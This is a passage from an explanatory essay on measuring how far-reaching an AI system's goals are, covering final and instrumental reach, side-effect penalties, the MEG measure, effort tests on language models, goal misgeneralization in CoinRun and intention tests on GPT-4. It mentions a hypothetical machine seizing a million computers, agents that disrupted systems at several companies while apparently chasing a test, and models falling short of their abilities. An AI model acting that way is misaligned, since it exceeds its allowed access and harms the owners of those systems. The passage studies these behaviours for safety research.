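The machine's control of the computers passes Ward and colleagues' test, because the machine would have no need to seize them if a million computers were going to do the sum anyway. Calling that control a side effect would therefore be misleading. Saying only that the machine has a worldwide goal would be equally misleading, since that would also describe a machine that wanted control of the world's computers as an end in itself. We should report two figures, both of which exclude side effects. A system's *final reach* is the extent of what it seeks as an end in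 itself, and its *instrumental reach* is the extent of what it seeks as a means.

| | Final reach | Instrumental reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Midgley's refrigerant** | Refrigerators that are safe to own, and perhaps the company's profits | A laboratory, and the market for the compound | The ozone layer, for more than a century |
| **Cyanobacterium** | Its own survival and division, if it has a goal at all | The water and light it uses | The atmosphere, for over two billion years |
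| **Agents at Hugging Face** | Success in one test, if METR is right about the motive | Computer systems at more than one company | Outages, repairs and investigations |
| **The machine with a sum** | One correct answer | A million computers for nine hours | Whatever their owners could not do in the meantime |

The two figures help us predict different things. If somebody gives the machine the right answer, it should have no further use for the computers, whereas a machine whose final goal was control would keep them. Instrumental reach also depends heavily on the situation. A patient machine might settle for one computer and protect it for a thousand years, making its instrumental reach small in space and very long in time. A machine with a better algorithm might need only an afternoon on a laptop. The final reach would be the same in all these cases.

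Instrumental reach should be reported because a tiny final goal doesn't make a system safe. If a machine takes over a hospital's computers, the hospital is no better off because the machine's final goal was only to do a sum, so the small goal shouldn't earn the system a reassuring score. Final reach still matters for safety when we decide how to respond, because giving the machine the answer might end the takeover. This could fail if the machine never stopped checking the answer, like the system whose goal was to be certain of its ice cream.

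The line between instrumental and final goals can also be hard to draw. People who start saving money to buy a house sometimes end up caring about the money itself, and they may not know when this happened. We may know that a poorly understood system seeks access to computers but not know why. We should then report its instrumental reach and say that its final reach is unknown.

### Whose light cone an externality lies outside

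In economics, an *externality* is an uncompensated cost that one party imposes on another. Lyons and colleagues define it as an event that is relevant to an agent's goals but lies outside that agent's cognitive light cone. Here, "outside" has to mean beyond what the agent can regulate. Bob wants to sleep, so the noise from his neighbour Alice's parties is relevant to his goals, but it lies outside his cone if he can do nothing about it.

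The definition refers to the cone of the *affected* agent. If it referred to Alice's cone, it wouldn't cover her parties, because she can turn the music down whenever she likes. Lyons and colleagues confirm this by saying that the recipient of an externality didn't choose it. Elsewhere, though, they blame externalities on the short-sightedness of their producers and on a failure to bring individual plans within the cone of the whole economy. They also follow the economist Ronald Coase in treating externalities as reciprocal, since stopping the parties for Bob's sake would harm Alice.

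One of these descriptions can apply without the others. A producer might know exactly what its pollutant does and keep producing it because the victims live far away. That producer isn't short-sighted, but the victims still can't regulate what happens to them. If Bob buys earplugs that work perfectly, Alice's noise may no longer count as an externality, even though she makes just as much of it and Bob has had to pay for the earplugs.

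More importantly for measuring reach, an externality isn't the same as a side effect. Suppose a saboteur poisons a town's water to make its people ill, and they can't detect the poison. The illness is an externality for the townspeople because it matters to them and they can't regulate it, but it is also what the saboteur intended. Lyons and colleagues also allow that severe weather can be an externality for someone without insurance, and the weather need not involve anyone's goals. Their definition depends on the victim's control over an event, not on whether anyone pursued it.

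### Training an agent to avoid side effects

Designers can try to prevent side effects without listing them all in advance. One approach is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it makes the world harder to put back. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, measure this by comparing the current state *s* with a baseline state *s*′, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

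$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

𝒮 is the set of all possible states, and *R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. It is 0 if the agent can never get there and 1 if it is already there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability. Suppose a robot can move freely around a room that contains a vase, and that reachability doesn't depend on how long each journey takes. If the robot breaks the vase, it can never again reach any state in which the vase is whole. These are half of all states, so the penalty is 1/2.

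In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli instead measure side effects by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. They choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and compare how well the agent could do on each after acting with how well it could do after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, so the agent is penalized for becoming more capable as well as for breaking things. This should discourage it from seizing a million computers.

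An agent that avoids distant effects because of a penalty can count as having a goal about them. Suppose walking straight past a vase is worth 10 to a robot but breaks the vase, which incurs a penalty of 5. Walking around it is worth 8, so the robot takes the detour. If the vase were going to survive either way, the robot would take the direct route for the full 10. By Ward and colleagues' test, the robot therefore intended to keep the vase whole, so the vase lies within its pursued reach. If the penalty covered the ozone layer, a robot chemist that chose a harmless refrigerant because of it would have a pursued reach as large as the planet.

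A penalty for side effects may keep a robot from breaking a vase without giving it a reason to protect the vase. Suppose a child is about to knock the vase over. If the baseline is what would happen if the robot did nothing from that moment on, the robot receives no penalty for letting it fall. Similarly, most drivers take care not to hit pedestrians without devoting their lives to road safety. It is better to report a limit like this separately from the outcomes that an agent would work to bring about.

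Depending on its baseline, a penalty meant to limit side effects can give an agent a more ambitious goal. If the penalty compares the present with the *starting* state, the robot has a reason to catch the vase, but also to stop people from making changes of their own. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of sushi on a conveyor belt, where an agent with this baseline has an incentive to keep a hungry person from eating the sushi. If the ozone layer or the world economy were part of the model, the same baseline could give an agent a reason to interfere on a planetary scale, even though its designers only wanted it to be careful.

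We also can't assume that an agent has learned the penalty its designers used. Suppose designers penalise a robot for changes that can't be undone, but train it only in rooms with blue vases. The robot may learn to avoid blue objects rather than irreversible changes, and then walk into a red vase and break it.

Finally, a penalty can cover only what the model includes. If a robot chemist had recommended CFCs in 1928 and its model had covered only laboratories and kitchens, it would have received no penalty for damaging the ozone layer. To penalise that damage, the model's designers would have had to include the upper atmosphere and predict what CFCs would do there over decades. An agent that planned with such a model could better avoid harming the atmosphere, but it would also know more about how to change it.

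## Measuring pursuit instead of influence

To work out whether Bob intended to destroy Alice's car, we had to know what the insurance payout and the garage were worth to him. With an unfamiliar system, we usually know only its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues therefore base their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), on behaviour. Following Dennett, they count a system as pursuing a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues that goal.

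The aim in inverse reinforcement learning, a related field, is to find the reward function that best explains an agent's behaviour. MEG instead measures how much a given reward function explains, which can be nothing.

### How the score works

We first choose a decision and a target. For the mouse on its track, the decision is which way to run and the target is whether it gets the cheese. We hypothesize that the mouse wants the cheese, so we assign a utility of +1 to getting it and −1 to missing it.

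A mouse can want cheese and still make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues work out what the hypothesis that a mouse wants cheese predicts at each level of success. Several policies may reach the same level. For example, a mouse could succeed 80 per cent of the time by always running towards the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right. Wanting cheese doesn't explain why a mouse would do better on one side. MacDermott and colleagues therefore pick the policy with the most *entropy*, which is the most random policy that reaches that level of success. At 80 per cent, a mouse following this policy runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time on both sides.

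For a single decision, each of these least committed policies gives every action a probability proportional to *e* raised to β times the action's expected utility. When β is zero, the mouse runs at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. When β is log 2, or about 0.69, it is four times as likely to run towards the cheese as away from it. A similar rule covers a series of decisions, where each choice also affects what the agent can do later.

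We then check these predictions against what the mouse does. For each policy, we take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual choice and average this over many runs. From this we subtract the average for pure chance, which gives every option the same probability. The score is the best result that any of the policies achieves:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\hat{\pi} \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \hat{\pi}(D \mid o_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

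Here *π* is the agent's actual policy, and Π*ᵤ* is the set of least committed policies for the utility function *U*. The sum runs over the agent's decisions *D*. For each decision, *o* is what the agent observes beforehand and *n* is the number of options it has.

For the mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50. A prediction at chance has −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that runs at random scores zero.

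We can also read the score as an amount of evidence. Each run by the perfect mouse doubles the odds that it is pursuing the cheese rather than running at random, so ten runs multiply the odds by 1,024. Ten runs by the 80-per-cent mouse typically multiply them by about 7.

A mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because a negative β predicts its behaviour equally well. MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results, good or bad, are an accident. To tell the two apart, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance.

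Doubling all the utilities makes no difference to the score, because halving β gives back the same policies.

Sometimes we have a target in mind but no particular utility function. For example, we may suspect that a video recommender is trying to change its users' tastes but not know in which direction. We can then score the target by the highest score that any utility function over it achieves. For the cheese, there are only three functions to try, because the mouse can want it, want to avoid it or not care.

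### A switch with two effects

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, an agent scores zero for a target it can't influence (Proposition 3.3). When nothing the agent does affects the target, every policy has the same expected utility. The prediction that assumes the least beyond that utility is that the agent acts at random, so the hypothesis that it is pursuing the target predicts its behavior no better than chance.

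The converse is false, because an agent can have complete influence over a target and still score zero. The random mouse scores zero, even though it could get the cheese every time if it ran the right way. In a slightly longer example, an agent has equal influence over two targets but scores very differently on them.

In a seaside house, a staircase lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs and is lit when the two switches are in opposite positions. Each evening somebody tosses a fair coin, *S*, and puts the downstairs switch up for heads and down for tails. The agent sees the result and always sets the upstairs switch, *D*, to the opposite position, so the stairs are always lit. The upstairs switch also controls a lighthouse across the bay, which shines when the switch is up and goes dark when it is down.

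The lamp is *N*, for near, and the lighthouse is *F*, for far. Once the coin has landed, the agent could have the lamp on or off, so its capacity for influence over the lamp is one bit. The same is true of the lighthouse. Capacity, like empowerment, doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to do.

The agent scores 0.69 nats for the lamp, because "it wants the stairs lit" predicts its choice every evening. It scores zero for the lighthouse. A utility function over the lighthouse can favour light, darkness or neither, but it can't depend on the coin. The policies based on it therefore put the switch up with the same probability after heads as after tails. Since the agent puts the switch up on half of all evenings, the policy that best predicts its choices is fifty-fifty, which is no better than chance.

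Now suppose somebody swaps the coin for one with tails on both sides. The downstairs switch is always down, the agent always puts the upstairs switch up, and the lighthouse shines every night. "It wants the lighthouse on" is now a perfect prediction, so the lighthouse also scores 0.69. The agent is the same as before and the lighthouse is still a side effect, but it looks just like a goal. Biased coins give results in between:

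| Chance of tails | Score for the lamp | Score for the lighthouse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In every row, the agent's capacity is one bit for each target. The rows differ in how often the agent's circumstances give it a reason to turn the lighthouse off.

Adding targets to a set can never lower its score, because the score is a maximum over utility functions and a utility function can ignore some of its targets. The lamp and the lighthouse together score 0.69, and adding the weather in Peru would leave the score at 0.69. A high score for a far-reaching set of targets is therefore not evidence of a far-reaching goal. We should look for the smallest set that achieves the full score, much as Ward and colleagues require a set of intended outcomes to be minimal.

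In the house with the fair coin, the lamp alone achieves it, but so do the coin and the lighthouse together, though neither does alone. "It wants the lighthouse to shine after tails and go dark after heads" predicts the agent's behaviour just as well as "it wants the stairs lit". The lighthouse hypothesis would be the natural one if the coin toss were a harbourmaster's instruction. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we can fully appreciate the goal-directedness of an agent that follows instructions only if we include the instruction among the targets. So even with a fair coin, we can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether its goal concerns the staircase or a lighthouse across the bay.

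### CliffWorld and the nearest goal

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. An agent starts in the top left corner, and the goal square is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. The agent gets +10 for being on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. With probability 0.3, wind blows it one square further up than its move would have taken it.

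For each policy, they calculated a score for the true reward function and the best score they could find for any reward function over the squares. To find the second score, they represented the reward function with a small neural network and adjusted the network until its predictions stopped improving.

In one experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time and followed the best policy otherwise. As the share of random actions rose from 10 to 50 to 90 per cent, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20 to 0.008 nats, and the best score found fell from 26.1 to 2.9 to 0.09. Both scores should fall, because an agent that acts almost at random doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

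Surprisingly, though, an agent that follows the best policy 90 per cent of the time scores only 2.4 for the true reward, even though it is clearly trying to reach the goal. An optimal policy in the other experiment scores 37.8. A likely reason is that MEG is based on a model in which mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward, whereas this agent is just as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. An agent can therefore pursue a goal and still score low because of the kind of mistakes it makes.

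In the other experiment, they extended the goal to as many as four squares along the top row and the last column, and measured an optimal policy for each version:

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Best score found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets bigger, with a small rise at the end. A bigger goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well, and doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The best score found hardly changes. (With one square it is lower than the score for the true reward, which can happen because the search may miss the best function and so gives only a lower bound.)

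When the goal has four squares, a different reward function predicts the agent's behaviour much better than the true one. The agent would be satisfied with any of the four squares, but it always heads for the nearest ones. A function that rewards only those squares explains why it goes there and not to the others, so it gets a higher score. Someone who chose the highest-scoring hypothesis would conclude that the agent's goal was narrower than it is.

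"Narrower" here means that fewer outcomes would satisfy the agent. This differs slightly from the scale of a goal, but the mistake is easy to make with either. Suppose a hiker caught in a storm would accept any shelter in the county and walks to the nearest hut. If we see this every time it rains, the goal that best predicts the hiker's behavior is being in that hut, and we learn nothing about the other shelters the hiker would have accepted.

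### What limits the measure

MacDermott and colleagues admit that the MEG score depends heavily on which variables we choose. If we count an agent's own actions as the target, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. They therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful. If we leave out the variable that the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. Even recording a target as on or off, instead of in finer steps, can change the score. They conclude that MEG measures the evidence of goals that a set of variables provides, and that finding no evidence doesn't show that an agent has no goals.

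This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in wide goals. To find that the prisoner is working for world peace, we would have to include relations between countries among the targets. A study that recorded only what happened in his cell would miss this goal, however long the study lasted.

To calculate MEG, we also need to run other policies in the environment and see how the targets turn out, so recordings of the agent's behaviour aren't enough, though we don't need a complete causal model. This is easy on a grid of 40 squares, but we can't try out many policies on the Earth's climate. For goals on that scale we would need a simulation, and an error in the simulation could change the score.

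The amount of computation required is another obstacle. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and warn that calculating the score may be intractable in complex environments. Estimating it from samples would take less computation but give only an approximate lower bound.

Finally, a score applies only to the circumstances in which we measured it. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment. In the simpler case of the two-tailed coin, one agent gets two scores for the lighthouse because its surroundings have changed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the circumstances might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

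### Ability and effort in language models

MEG has trouble telling an agent that isn't trying from one that isn't able. A mouse that runs the right way 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 nats whether it is half-hearted or merely clumsy. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities should allow:

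$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

*R* is the model's result on a task. "Random" is the result of acting at random, and "full" is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower, and towers built at random average 15 cm. If the model could average 17 cm but averages only 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

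To estimate the "full" result, they broke each task into parts and tested the model on each part alone. In one task, the model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of about 10 per cent. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers, each time adding errors from the separate test to the true heights and stacking the two blocks that seemed tallest.

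In another task, the model received the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers, while 20 per cent of its actions were replaced with random ones and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs of each version. Most models fell short of their abilities on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take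 more measurements, and continued without taking them.

The models' abilities didn't explain which ones scored well. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given pair of towers when this was the whole task, but they did no better than the others when they also had to plan. The ranking of the models was similar across all four tasks and broadly similar in a test of persistence, where a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up.

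Longer conversations can make language models less accurate, so Everitt and colleagues tested whether this explained why the models fell short of their abilities. They led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they tackled the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level its abilities allowed, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

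These results support the claim that effort is separate from ability, but the test may be too easy. A commentator in the forum thread *GDM paper* put the scores of Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 per cent and GPT-4's above 70 per cent. If the best models of early 2025 were already that close to the maximum, we can't use the test to find out whether today's models try harder. The commentator also pointed out that the method works only when a task can be divided into separate parts and the results on the parts predict the result on the whole.

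The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which could conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops early may therefore be pursuing another goal rather than lacking motivation. The method measures how hard a model works toward an assigned goal, but it can't identify goals that nobody assigned or measure how large they are.

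Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give an example of a model drawn to something outside its instructions. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to navigate to a goal square on grids of different sizes. It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

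Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. On another grid, with two equally short paths to the goal, it took the path with the key about two-thirds of the time. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A study that measured only how well the model reached the goal square would have recorded these detours as carelessness.

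They also found that some mistakes may come from false beliefs rather than a lack of effort. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be luck, because an inaccurate grid will sometimes happen to justify a bad move. Even so, the result suggests that we can misjudge an agent's effort if we compare its actions with the real world rather than with the agent's representation of it.

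### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MEG measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Several interpretations of the same system may predict its behaviour successfully, and Dennett's approach gives no reason to call only one of them true.

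Part of Rajcic and Søgaard's case is a set of puzzles for MEG. If there is no cheese on the grid, every route is equally good, so we can't tell a mouse that wanders at random from one that is looking for cheese. They say this makes any agent goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. MEG gives all these mice a score of zero, but they reply that zero is also the highest score available, so all the mice are still "equally" goal-directed. This reply isn't convincing, because if the score measures evidence, zero means that we have none, even though no mouse could have given us more.

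They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that whether the mouse is pursuing the black hole depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we record only whether the mouse ends up inside, it scores zero, because both directions lead there. If we record which way it went in, a mouse that always goes left can get the maximum score.

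Their strongest point is that we can always add another condition to a proposed goal, and there is no general way to tell which version an agent has. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just not to be hungry, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. The choice of version also affects the goal's scale, because "not to be hungry today" and "not to be hungry this winter" cover very different lengths of time.

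They also object that MEG considers one agent at a time. If two mice are after the same cheese, each one's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. We could treat the second mouse as a part of the first one's environment that has fixed habits, but the result would be unreliable if the second mouse changed its habits in response to the first. This could be a problem in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents were reading each other's messages.

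Clark replies in *The Veto Variable* (2026) that a measure like MEG makes the interpretation explicit, because its score is always relative to a stated goal or set of goals. He accepts that the score shows only that *some* goal predicts the behaviour well, not that this goal is the agent's own.

This seems a good answer to the claim that measurement can't be objective. Two people who choose the same targets, decisions and circumstances will get the same score, even if they disagree about what a goal is. Speed is relative too. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves slowly relative to the seats and quickly relative to the track, but neither speed is a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures may be useful in practice, provided researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures only in suitable settings.

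But stating the candidate goals doesn't guarantee that they are good ones. Suppose an observer watches the house by the sea while the coin has two tails, and lists the lighthouse as the only target. The observer and everyone who repeats the calculation will get a score of 0.69 nats, even though the agent only wants to light the stairs.

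## Testing for goals by changing the circumstances

A gardener waters her tomato seedlings every evening in April. She may want tomatoes in August, or she may simply like healthy seedlings, and we can't tell which by watching her water them. MacDermott and colleagues prove a general version of this (Theorem 4.1). Call the agent's decisions *D*, the nearer outcome *S* and the farther outcome *T*. Suppose that *S* carries all the influence, so that once we know *S*, learning *D* tells us nothing more about *T*. Then

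$$\text{MEG}_T(D) \le \text{MEG}_S(D)$$

The gardener's behaviour must look at least as directed at the seedlings as at the tomatoes.

To prove this, they turn any goal about *T* into a goal about *S* that recommends the same choices. Each value of *S* gets the average utility of the outcomes it leads to:

$$u_S(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\, u_T(t)$$

Suppose a tomato crop is worth 10 to the gardener, and healthy seedlings produce a crop 90% of the time and sickly ones 20% of the time. Someone who doesn't care about tomatoes, but values healthy seedlings at 9 and sickly ones at 2, would have reason to water exactly as she does.

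MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we don't have to look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence that an agent has goals, because an agent aiming at next week must also appear to be aiming at tomorrow. But the same theorem means it is hard to tell how far ahead the agent is aiming, since a goal for tomorrow always explains its behaviour at least as well as a goal for next week.

The theorem doesn't apply to every means. The gardener opens the greenhouse window on warm evenings and shuts it on cold ones, so she doesn't appear to want it open or shut for its own sake. Her behaviour suggests this because the weather changes which position is best for the seedlings. To test whether she also wants the seedlings for the sake of something else, we need a change in what healthy seedlings lead to. If she stops watering them on the day the radio forecasts a blight that will kill every tomato plant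 in July, she probably wanted the seedlings for their tomatoes.

We usually have to make such changes ourselves. We can guarantee an outcome, make it worthless, change which actions lead to it, or block the usual way of reaching it.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Suppose a neighbour promises the gardener as many tomatoes as she wants in August. Watering still helps the seedlings, but she no longer needs to do it to get tomatoes. If she stops, she was probably watering to get tomatoes. We would learn less by installing a sprinkler, because she would stop watering whether she wanted tomatoes or healthy seedlings.

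Ward and colleagues use this idea to adapt their definition of intention to cases where we don't know how much the agent values each outcome. An agent *behaviourally intends* an outcome if it changes its policy when we guarantee that outcome. As before, they allow sets of outcomes, but each set must be minimal.

They apply the definition to CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Only the coin earned a reward, but getting it always meant reaching the end of the level too, so the researchers couldn't tell from the agent's success in training which it was pursuing. When they put the coin in random places, the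 agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

Counting coins would have been misleading, because an agent that just runs to the right will often hit the coin on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent.

Agents trained on more varied levels learned a different goal. Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much better at going for the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of their training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

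Ward and colleagues conclude that the original agent didn't intend to get the coin, because it kept running to the end even with a coin directly in front of it. They conclude that the agent with more varied training did intend to get the coin, because it stopped running to the end when placed in the same position. This test is looser than their definition, which requires the coin to be guaranteed and not just within easy reach. They also couldn't check every set of outcomes that included the coin, so the original agent's result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

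In trials reported in 2024, a user who feared a heart attack asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4 about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user to seek help.

In another trial, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and when the user said "apple", it tried another hint. When the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that this was a good choice. When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it worked towards "monkey" first and moved on once the user had said it.

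The test can also give misleading results. GPT-4 translated some dangerous instructions for a user, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the thing described. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named it. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention led it to put more weight on avoiding harm and less on being helpful. The added sentence told GPT-4 that the user already had the knowledge, but it also named the danger. A fairer test would include a version that only named the danger.

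One sentence can sometimes redirect a model without changing what its actions would achieve. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analyses 201 cases in which researchers interrupted a model while it was reasoning about its next move on a grid and inserted a sentence saying that its second choice was correct. When the model had given less than 70 per cent probability to the move it eventually made, the inserted sentence always changed its preferred move. Even when that probability was at least 95 per cent, the preferred move changed 62.5 per cent of the time. The researchers also tried a neutral sentence of similar form, a control that the ambulance trial lacked.

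*Instrumental Choices* (2026) takes more precautions. Its tests for language-model agents come in matched versions that vary, among other things, whether a questionable action would be useful, whether the agent has permission to take it and how clear the agent's instructions are. If an agent takes the action just as often when the action is useless, usefulness probably wasn't the reason.

### Making the outcome worthless

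A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing because it wants the food, or because past rewards have made pressing a habit. To find out which, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made some of the rats averse to the earned food and the others averse to the free food by pairing that food with an injection that made the rats ill, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) explain in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*.

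Finally, Adams and Dickinson let the rats press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. The rats that had developed an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing the lever now pressed it less than the others did. They couldn't have learned to press less during the test, because pressing brought them nothing. It seems they had learned which food the lever produced and no longer wanted it. The illness alone can't explain the difference, since later tests confirmed that both groups had aversions of similar strength. The result was the same whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

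Rats trained for much longer often keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Until the food loses its value, a rat pressing to get it can look exactly like one pressing out of habit.

Langosco and colleagues found something similar in a maze game where an agent needed keys to open chests but earned rewards only for opening the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. They then reversed the proportions, which made half the keys useless. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though fetching the spare keys delayed its rewards. It had learned to pursue keys, which had been only a means to the reward.

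### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a test of this kind to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water as well as any valve, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate this with another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Because of some ice, it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

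$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3. If we move the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten, a mouse that wants it should start going left. It should also start going left if we leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that it ends up on the wrong side 75 per cent of the time. If we do both, it should keep going right.

The mouse has to be able to learn about these changes, for example over many trials. If we changed the ice secretly for a single trial, even the hungriest mouse would make the same choice as before.

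We can use the same method to separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse adapts to changes in the ice, either because it wants the cheese or because it likes being on the right. To find out which, we give it the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up. If it still adapts to the ice, it cares about its position for its own sake. If it stops adapting, its position was only a means to the cheese.

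The gardener's case works the same way. If a blight is certain to kill the plants in July, healthy seedlings no longer lead to tomatoes. Suppose we then move the seedlings to drier soil, so that they need twice as much water. If the gardener still adjusts her watering to keep them healthy, she cares about the seedlings themselves.

An ordinary thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test because it doesn't adapt when the heater starts to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same is true of many AI systems whose policies no longer change after training. Kenton and colleagues say simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

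This test can reveal that a system is influencing something nobody meant it to pursue. One proposal for stopping recommender systems from changing people's opinions is to reward them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks. But if developers build that model from past data, and people's opinions start to respond differently to what they see, the data will change, and so will the policy the system learns. On Kenton and colleagues' account, the system would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

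MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues don't say what makes something a mechanism we can change, rather than an ordinary variable. We can describe the same mouse either way, but it counts as an agent under only one of the descriptions. Kenton and colleagues' definition also gives only a yes or no, while MEG measures degrees. Combining the two methods seems promising, since we could use Kenton and colleagues' method to identify what to change and MEG to measure how much the behaviour changes in response.

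### Blocking the usual route

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. Both take a straight path if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it and stay there, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he finds a way round or over it. Romeo changes his path to reach the same end, while the filings' path is fixed.

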